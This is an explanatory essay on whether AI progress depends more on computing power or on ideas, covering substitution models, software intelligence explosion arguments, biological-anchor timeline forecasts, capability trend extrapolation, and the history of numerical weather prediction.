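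Even the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. If a company switches once to mixture-of-experts transformers, then has no new ideas but trains a larger model every year, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so by that measure its rate of progress is zero. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is therefore partly counting the growth in computing power twice.

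Alpha-beta pruning follows the same pattern, saving a chess program more work the deeper it can search. Because of this pattern, a shortage of computing power could also slow algorithmic progress. Some ideas would stop gaining in value, and researchers might not recognise new ones. The transformer's advantage was modest in the smallest experiments, and an idea that does worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale would look like a failure to anyone with a small machine. People with small budgets have also gained less from the past decade's ideas than the headline figures suggest. A 20-fold gain is less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give over ten years.

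Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why the successful ideas favoured large machines. Companies expected more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would use it, and little reason to look for the best method for a fixed amount of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might start looking for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, and find them. The data so far can't rule this out, because the growth hasn't stopped.

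Growth in computing power also depends on ideas. Lu argues, without new data, that companies can keep scaling only if chips, number formats and software keep becoming more efficient. He uses a standard scaling law in which the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^(−κ), where C is computing power. With his illustrative κ of 0.063, halving that part of the loss takes about 60,000 times more computing power. Nobody could have paid for many such increases at constant prices, so some of the credit given to computing power belongs to the engineers who made it cheaper.

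### Replacing researchers with computing power

Past shares can't show what would happen if one input grew and the other stayed still. For that, we can return to the formula in the introduction, which economists call the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. With a parameter ρ in place of σ, it reads

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace at which AI algorithms improve, K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour, and α is the weight on computing power. The parameter ρ = (σ − 1)/σ also measures how easily the inputs replace each other. The inputs are perfect substitutes when ρ = 1 and complements when ρ is below zero.

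Take equal weights and ρ = −0.2, and set both inputs to 1, so that the pace is also 1. If labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and the formula becomes (½)^(−5) = 32. Research can therefore become at most 32 times faster, however many researchers join. The formula treats the inputs symmetrically, so unlimited computing power with the same researchers also raises the pace at most 32-fold. Most of the increase in the input comes too late to do much good:

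| Growth in one input, with the other fixed | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 10.4-fold |
| 1 million-fold | 23.6-fold |
| Unlimited | 32-fold |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is about 6 when ρ is −0.4 and 1,024 when ρ is −0.1. There is no ceiling when ρ is zero or higher.

L counts labour, which is only a proxy for ideas, so this does not settle whether computing power can replace ideas. A laboratory that doubles its staff may get twice as many small refinements and still not invent the transformer. The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median employee.

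Labour also differs from ideas in that it is used up each day, while an idea such as the transformer remains available to everyone. Holding L fixed therefore means that the same people keep working and having new ideas. A test of computing power without new concepts would require them to stop having ideas. The ceiling of 32 is a limit on the speed of discovery, so we can't use it to estimate how far a fixed set of ideas can take a system.

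### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated both values of σ, 2.58 and about zero, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes, a company should use much more of whichever becomes cheaper. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies have bought far more of it per employee. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, which gives the σ of 2.58.

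That assumes an operation was as useful for research in 2024 as in 2014. But a company that trains models a thousand times larger may need experiments a thousand times larger to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts large experiments instead of operations. The price of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace it. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

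The second result rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, and they admit that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year: 90% of its computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training.

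The first result isn't solid either, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way. They call this qualitatively similar to their main result, but a σ below 1 would make the inputs weak complements rather than substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could get better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen numbers of people and amounts of computing power, then comparing what the teams achieve. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

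### Would a shortage of computing power stop AI researchers?

The dispute matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, have argued that a lack of computing power for experiments would soon end it. They pointed out that labour and machinery in American manufacturing have an elasticity σ of about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about six times faster.

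In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson gives many reasons to doubt this. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because people reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Reorganising a factory takes years, but AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.

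He also argues that a ceiling of six is implausible because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and make every piece of software faster. Only one of these approaches would have to avoid the bottleneck, and a washing-machine factory has far fewer to try.

The formula can also give absurd results. If today's AI researchers had only an abacus, the formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.4 would imply that replacing it with a modern data centre would speed up their research at most sixfold. A defender can reply that equal weights describe a laboratory where more of either input would help about equally, whereas the abacus laboratory has far too little computing power. That seems right, but it means that the ceilings apply only to a laboratory that is already balanced. AI companies spend heavily on both top researchers and chips, which suggests that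 they are not severely short of either, though it doesn't show that more of either would help equally.

Davidson's most important objection is that research depends on the number of experiments researchers can run, rather than on computing power itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The sceptic answers that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these need more computing power as the models grow. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

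Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that last reply. If most of the measured progress came from using two ideas at ever larger scale, steady progress doesn't show that researchers made discoveries at a steady rate. Kaplan's mistake also shows that small experiments can mislead researchers about large models. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve this. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. The disagreement is mainly about how well small experiments predict large ones, which probably varies by the kind of idea.

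Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value matters little when total research labour is up to 1,000 times what humans contribute, but a great deal at 100,000 times. The formula already gives a noticeable gap at 1,000 times, with research going about 10 times faster if ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster if ρ = 0. At 100,000 times, research goes about 20 and 316 times faster, respectively. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. His estimate is tentative and comes from what he calls a rough research note, but it is far above what the manufacturing figures would suggest.

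### Does AI progress already sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI now improves itself strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

1. The growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. Both have been growing about threefold a year, which gives 1.
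2. The extra research effort that comes from a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the combined benchmark score described above.
3. The number of points on the index that come from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so progress would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

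The feedback from AI to AI development is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

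The margin is smaller than it looks, because the first quantity, the returns to research effort, is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. Using 1.9 and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 8%, just below the 9% that comes from the staff's own estimates. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably getting close. However, if better algorithms need larger training runs to show their value, the third quantity will be lower than 6.5 on fixed hardware, and the threshold will be higher.

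Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that shows more directly how computing power performs in place of researchers. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human labour continued to bring improvements. The agents' costs include running both the agents and their experiments. The agents' results come from a single run on a single task, and better agents may get further. But results on this task are easy to check, since anyone can time the training, and the agents still ran out of useful ideas while they had computing power available.

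## Can the arrival of powerful AI be forecast from computing power?

Effective compute gives forecasters a simple way to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. They estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, project the growth of effective compute, and work out when enough will be available. Records of past growth help with the projection. But nobody has trained such a system, so many forecasters base their estimate of the computation needed on the human brain.

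In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec again used his comparison with the retina, this time estimating that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and bring strong AI. They reached it in time, but without producing strong AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 10^16 in 1999 and forecast human-level AI for 2029.

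Both men estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but left out the computing power needed to train one. Training a modern AI system takes vastly more computation than producing any single answer.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report that focused on training to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* defines this as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

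Cotra began with several "anchors", biological comparisons used to estimate how much computation training might require. The lowest treats a human life as the training run. With Erdil's figures, a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second uses 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 30 years. The highest adds up the computation done by every animal brain over evolution, a total of more than 10^40 FLOP.

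Between these extremes, she imagined a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how many examples it would need to learn from. The computation each example requires depends on how long the network must run before it gets feedback. If that takes an hour instead of a second, each example requires 3,600 times as much computation, and if it takes a year, about 30 million times as much. She assigned 90% of her probability to the anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives her median as 10^35 FLOP. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

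She then projected the price of computation and how much a developer would spend on one training run, which together give the largest affordable run in each year. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Her probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of her estimates of the computation required that fall within that year's largest affordable run. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that this gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

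### How much depends on the assumed need

A stripped-down version of the calculation has only three inputs. If the largest training run uses C operations, powerful AI needs R, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

t = log(R/C) / log(g).

Suppose C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and R, with today's methods, is 10^33 FLOP. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of two million. If computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency doesn't improve, that takes about nine years. If efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the time falls to 5.4 years. The following table also shows the times if R is a thousand times smaller or larger.

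| Assumed need | Computing power 5×, no gain in efficiency | Efficiency also 3× a year | Efficiency also 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 4.7 years | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 10^33 FLOP | 9.0 years | 5.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 13.3 years | 7.9 years | 6.3 years |

Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated requirement moves the forecast date by only a few years. A thousandfold error moves it by 4.3 years in the first column and by 2.5 in the second. But the anchors differ by much more than a thousandfold. Going from 10^24 to 10^40 FLOP would take nearly 14 years even at 15-fold growth, and choosing between those anchors is a judgement about which biological comparison is right. Developers have in a sense already tested the lowest anchor, since Erdil notes that leading models passed 10^24 FLOP around 2023 and still lacked many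 human abilities.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to forecast powerful AI without relying on biology. Their Direct Approach starts from a language model's loss on human text. The reducible part of that loss is also the average evidence, per token, that a text came from the model and not from a person. An ideal judge adds up this evidence across the text. If the reducible loss is 0.01 (in natural-log units), the judge needs about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, since ln(100) is about 4.6. A model that could write something as long as a scientific paper without being detected could presumably do much of the thinking behind one. A scaling law then estimates the training compute needed to make the reducible loss that small.

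Barnett and Besiroglu meant this as an upper bound, because a model can do useful work without sounding like a person. The bound is loose. To go unnoticed for ten times as long, a model needs a gap ten times smaller. If the gap shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), that takes about five million times more computing power. With the exponent of 0.063 that Lu used for illustration, it takes nearly 10^16 times more. Human experts also take longer than an ideal judge to detect a model, and the forecaster has to guess how much longer. The Direct Approach avoids guessing about brains, but it still requires guessing how far a scaling law holds and whether imitating the text of a paper amounts to doing the research.

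### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected brain-based forecasting altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the date depends on the available computing power, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Write C(t) for the computing power available in year t, k(t) for the state of knowledge, and R(k) for the need given that knowledge. Powerful AI becomes possible once

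C(t) ≥ R(k(t)).

Forecasters have good graphs of C, but they have no graph of k and know almost nothing about R, so more careful work on C doesn't bring them much closer to predicting when powerful AI will arrive.

On this view, the brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed to produce intelligence by its own methods. Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast powerful AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

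Cotra accounted for new knowledge by assuming that the computing power needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past. It seemed to imply that developers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computing power and nothing invented after 2017, and so without the transformer. They could also have played professional-level Go with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. He found neither believable. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on language models, since the transformer alone reduced the computing power needed by far more than a factor of two. A steady halving could still be about right as an average over several decades, with a few big jumps and many quiet years, but it would not reliably predict progress in any particular decade.

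Yudkowsky also thought that an estimate based on the most efficient method known today is likely to be too high. People seldom forget how to do things, so later methods will probably need less computing power. Widening the range around the estimate's median doesn't correct this error.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits. If developers could build transformative AI by an expensive, unimaginative route once they could afford 10^35 FLOP, a better idea would only bring the date forward. That seems a fair defence of the calculation, but it gives up 2052 as the best guess. The year becomes something closer to a deadline, and only if the expensive route works and computing power keeps growing.

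### Was algorithmic progress the mistake?

By early 2026, most people who followed AI closely thought 2052 was too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses a comparison of the old assumptions with Epoch's data to find what went wrong. Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on hers, were close on spending and the price of computation. Both expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch estimates that it tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander concludes that correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

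His diagnosis holds up for the growth rates. If overall growth was expected to be 3.6-fold and efficiency gains 1.3-fold, the expected growth in computing power was about 2.8-fold, but computing power actually grew 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency term therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Training runs also got longer each year, which neither model included, and this helps explain the rest.

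Cotra said she had spent less time on this term than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, partly because nobody can directly optimise a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Without that adjustment, efficiency would have grown about 1.7-fold a year, so the adjustment accounts for only about a third of the gap between her 1.3 and the figure of 3.0. The rest came from relying on the study. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. The threefold figure is also uncertain, as the spread of estimates in the previous section shows.

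The growth rates explain only part of the change in the forecast. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be the comparison Alexander relies on, makes two changes to Davidson's model. The original model put full automation of the economy around 2040 and assumed it would require 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Epoch's faster growth rates move the date to late 2034. Lowering the requirement to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, with the old growth rates, moves it to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, or around 2030 after allowing for slower growth later on. The lower requirement therefore brought the date forward more than the faster growth did, but Alexander's account mentions only the growth.

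The case for the lower compute requirement is also much weaker. The update uses a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and keeps Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. It acknowledges that the 2.5% figure is "hard to ground empirically" and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially.

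Alexander says that the revised date of 2030 matches the current mood. It agrees with other forecasts, many of which come from people looking at the same trends. The forecast's growth rates have now been checked against actual data, but the amount of computing power it assumes powerful AI will need can't be checked until someone builds the system.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure determined Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust something else. The commenter notes that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, to a median of 2040, she changed about five things, and none was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that she used the only study of its kind then available, which left her little room to choose. Outsiders can't settle whether she chose the conclusion first,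 but the 2022 revision shows that she could have reached a much earlier date without changing her estimate of algorithmic progress, the term that Alexander blames.

### Extrapolating what AI can do

Forecasters can extrapolate AI abilities directly instead of guessing how much computing power powerful AI would need. Ho and colleagues built their capability score from benchmark results, without using dates or computing power, and then plotted it against time. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of that measure, had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

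The index's scores are easy to forecast but hard to interpret. Epoch AI itself says that a value is an abstract number, and it can be translated only into expected results on benchmarks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, points out a further difficulty. In its human comparisons, most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the post uses four.

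Real work is a harder test. A November 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Publications* page tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but they are closer than another benchmark would be to what forecasters care about, which is the ability to do real work.

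METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive scale. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In a test in March 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

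Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. AI would get there in late 2027 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower rate. The range is narrow, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the whole extrapolation lies beyond what it can measure reliably. Someone also still has to decide how much is needed, in this case how long a horizon. Alexander reports one team's guess that a horizon of a few weeks to a few months would let AI seriously speed up its own development. He doubts that years are necessary, since people can split most long projects into shorter ones.

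Both trend lines depend on computing power, although neither includes it as a variable. Developers achieved these gains while the computing power used in their training runs grew about four- or fivefold a year, and nobody knows what the trends would look like if that growth stopped.

### Erdil's case for task difficulty

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but thinks it fails for tasks AI can't yet do at all, where he expects most of the economic gains. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, extrapolated their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2016 the researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that left out programming, mathematics and question answering, three of the abilities that mattered most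 by 2025.

Erdil prefers to ask what a task requires, and he uses the brain as proof that these resources are enough: about 10^15 FLOP per second to run a model, 10^24 FLOP to train it, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers already have the first three for most tasks but lack the algorithm, which this report counts as an idea.

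He then estimates how much computing power it would take to find that idea. The algorithm must be smaller than 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the human genome. Finding it should take less than 10^45 FLOP, a limit he derives from how much useful computation evolution could physically have performed. He estimates that people have used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP so far, and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, three more orders of magnitude give a 3-in-15 chance of reaching it, or 20%. He halves this because the model may be wrong, to get a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers that too low, since developers could use a worse algorithm and compensate with more training and inference compute.

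This is the boldest attempt to express conceptual progress as an amount of computation, and its result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood. Evolution searched blindly, while researchers can reason about what to try next, which should make the smaller amounts of computation more likely. But AI companies spend much of their computing power on training and running models of known design, and it's unclear how much of that counts as searching for a new one. The calculation is useful for showing that a human-level system by 2030 needn't be absurd, but I wouldn't rely on the 10% estimate.

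### Why forecasters still disagree by decades

In Alexander's summary, current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail. Forecasters with the same data on chips and training runs can differ this much because the data cover a period of very fast growth, and a long forecast depends on what happens when that growth slows.

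Growth in AI computing will have to slow at some point. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. Three more years at that rate would take it past $2.5 trillion a year. *Takeoff speeds update* predicts that energy supply will start to limit training runs at around 10^29 FLOP, and chips and data at around 10^30.

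In the earlier example, computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If the largest training run stops growing at 10^29 FLOP, which it reaches after 3.3 years, efficiency might still triple every year. But a shortage of computing power could slow those gains too, so the last column assumes that efficiency improves by just 50% a year after that point.

| Assumed need | Growth continues | Computing power stops at 10^29 FLOP | Efficiency also slows to 1.5× a year |
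|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2.8 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 10^33 FLOP | 5.4 years | 8.4 years | 17 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 7.9 years | 15 years | 34 years |

All nine answers start from the same training run and the same growth rates. If growth continues, a millionfold disagreement about how much computing power is needed changes the forecast date by five years. If both kinds of growth slow down, it changes the date by more than 30 years. A sudden stop is unlikely, but a gradual slowdown would also spread the dates further apart.

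Forecasters also mean different things by arrival. In Davidson's model, AI counts as able to automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use it within a year, whether or not they do so. A forecaster who defines arrival as a change in the economy will give a later date than Davidson, even if the two agree about the technology.

People who think that powerful AI requires a concept nobody has yet found can accept every figure in these tables and still reject the dates. They wouldn't assign R any value, 10^36 or otherwise, because they think today's methods wouldn't reach the goal at any affordable scale. They might change their minds if more computing power produced the missing abilities without a new method. Unless that happens, their forecast depends on when someone will have the idea, and data on chips are little help in predicting that.

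## Why have weather forecasts improved with computing power?

Weather forecasting is the best example of computing power improving the prediction of a complicated system. Thompson and colleagues calculate that the computing power of NOAA, the American weather agency, grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), a five-day forecast is now about as good as a one-day forecast was in 1982. But forecasters also gained better theory, better numerical methods and weather satellites in those decades, so computing power explains only part of the improvement.

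### Richardson's starting data

In the early 20th century, forecasters looked for an old weather map that resembled the current one and assumed the weather would develop as it had then. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson doubted this method, since astronomers don't predict the planets' positions by assuming that history repeats itself. He divided the atmosphere into boxes and applied the laws of physics to each one by hand. According to the Met Office's *Celebrating 100 years of scientific forecasting*, he needed more than six weeks to produce a six-hour forecast for a single location. His forecast, published in 1922, was for an absurd change in surface air pressure of 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal pressure.

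In *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, Peter Lynch describes repeating Richardson's calculation on a computer. He got a pressure change of 145.4 hectopascals where Richardson had 145.1, so Richardson's arithmetic was good. Lynch then smoothed the starting data with a digital filter and ran the forecast again. The predicted change fell to less than one hectopascal, which was realistic.

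Winds and pressures in the real atmosphere are nearly in balance. Small measurement errors upset this balance in the data, so the equations produce large, fast ripples called gravity waves. Richardson's forecast was wrong because he treated the brief pressure change from these waves as a lasting trend. A modern computer doing the same calculation with his data would have produced the same wrong forecast in a fraction of a second.

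Richardson also lacked computing power. He thought it would take 64,000 people to calculate the weather as fast as it happened, and Lynch cites an estimate of a million. But forecasters also lacked regular measurements from high in the atmosphere, stable numerical methods, and an understanding of balance in the atmosphere. More calculation couldn't have made up for any of these.

### Simpler equations for ENIAC

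In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann recruited the meteorologist Jule Charney to forecast the weather by computer. Gravity waves were a problem for them too, because a simulation becomes unstable if a wave crosses more than about one grid box in a single time step. The longest safe step is therefore roughly

Δt = Δx / c,

where Δx is the distance between grid points and c is the speed of the fastest wave. With points 100 km apart, a gravity wave moving at 300 metres per second limits the step to about five and a half minutes. If the fastest thing in the model is a weather system moving at 30 metres per second, the step can be almost an hour.

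As Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, explains, Charney derived equations that left gravity waves out altogether. This reduced the amount of computation and also removed the cause of Richardson's failure. The simplest version treats the atmosphere as a single layer, in which each parcel of air keeps the same total spin as it moves:

D(ζ + f)/Dt = 0.

Here ζ is the air's spin relative to the ground, f is the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation, and D/Dt is the rate of change for someone travelling with the air.

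In 1950, Charney's team solved this equation on ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, for a grid of 19 by 16 points. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) presented four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute, including sorting punch cards. Two years later, the team's own computer could compute the same kind of forecast in five minutes.

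The forecasts were encouraging but not very accurate. When Lynch recreated them, he found that in three of the four cases, assuming no change in the weather would have given an average error about as small or smaller. However, three of the forecasts did much better than that assumption when scored on how well they predicted gradients.

The first models with several layers did worse than the single-layer model, so forecasters went back to the simpler model and used it for almost a decade. They later returned to fuller equations that include gravity waves, once they knew how to balance the starting data and had computers fast enough for the shorter time steps these equations need.

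### The price of detail

Doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions gives it eight times as many boxes. A wave also crosses each box in half the time, so the model needs twice as many time steps, and the total computation rises 16-fold.

Thompson and colleagues report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. With the shorter time step included, the finer horizontal grid alone implies about 13,000 times as much computation. Refining the vertical layers by the same factor would have raised this to about 300,000 times. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting points to see how uncertain the result is, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100. A common goal is a 1 km grid with more layers and variables, which would represent mountain ranges much better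 but need about 2,000 times as much computing power.

By the time massively parallel computers arrived, forecasters had adopted better methods of stepping through time, which cut the operations needed for the same problem almost a hundredfold. Because halving the grid spacing takes 16 times as much computation, that saving is enough to halve the spacing once but not twice.

### How much did the computers contribute?

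Thompson and colleagues studied weather forecasting alongside chess, Go, protein folding and oil exploration. Differences in computing power accounted for 94% of the variation in performance for three-day weather forecasts, the highest share, and 49% for Go, the lowest. The average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an improvement of about a third of a degree. At that rate, improving forecasts by another full degree would take a thousandfold increase.

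The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasts improved and computers got faster over the same decades, and any two steady trends will correlate whether or not one causes the other. In these data, the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power, so the year alone would predict forecast errors nearly as well as computing power does. The number of satellites might too.

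Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on NOAA's own tests to show that computing power caused the improvement. Before buying a faster machine, NOAA can let a forecast that normally has to finish in one hour run for two. If the result is better, a machine twice as fast is worth having. These tests are good evidence that extra computing power helps, but they can't show how much of the improvement since 1972 came from it.

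They also compared changes in accuracy with changes in computing power, which removes the trend the two share. For three-day forecasts, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power shrank to about a fifth of a degree, and computing power accounted for 37% of the variation instead of 94%. They found no statistically reliable effect for forecasts of four to seven days, although Thompson told MIT News that performance "really jumps" when NOAA installs a bigger computer. The researchers note that programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware. That is plausible, but it also means that programmers deserve some of the credit. The measure of computing power is also rough, because it covers the capacity of NOAA's whole system, not the operations behind each forecast.

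In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) give three main reasons for 30 years of progress at ECMWF: better models, in both resolution and physics; more observations; and better data assimilation, which combines new measurements with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Computing power makes finer grids possible and helps with data assimilation, but it doesn't supply new observations, such as those from satellites.

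Testing each upgrade before adopting it is a better guide to its effect than the historical record. ECMWF describes a period in which such tests showed improvements while the measured skill of its main forecast stayed the same. One possible reason is that the weather had become harder to predict. The evidence supports the view that computing power has had a large effect, but I wouldn't put a percentage on it.

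### Lorenz's limit

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't make forecasts accurate indefinitely far ahead, because nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly. In 1966, Charney and colleagues reported that small errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the two-week limit on forecasts to this result, although people usually credit the limit to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

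Lorenz argued in 1969 that each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before, because errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. A mistake about a few clouds can eventually become a mistake about a storm, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. If errors instead always doubled every five days, each halving would add five days to the forecast, and there would be no final limit.

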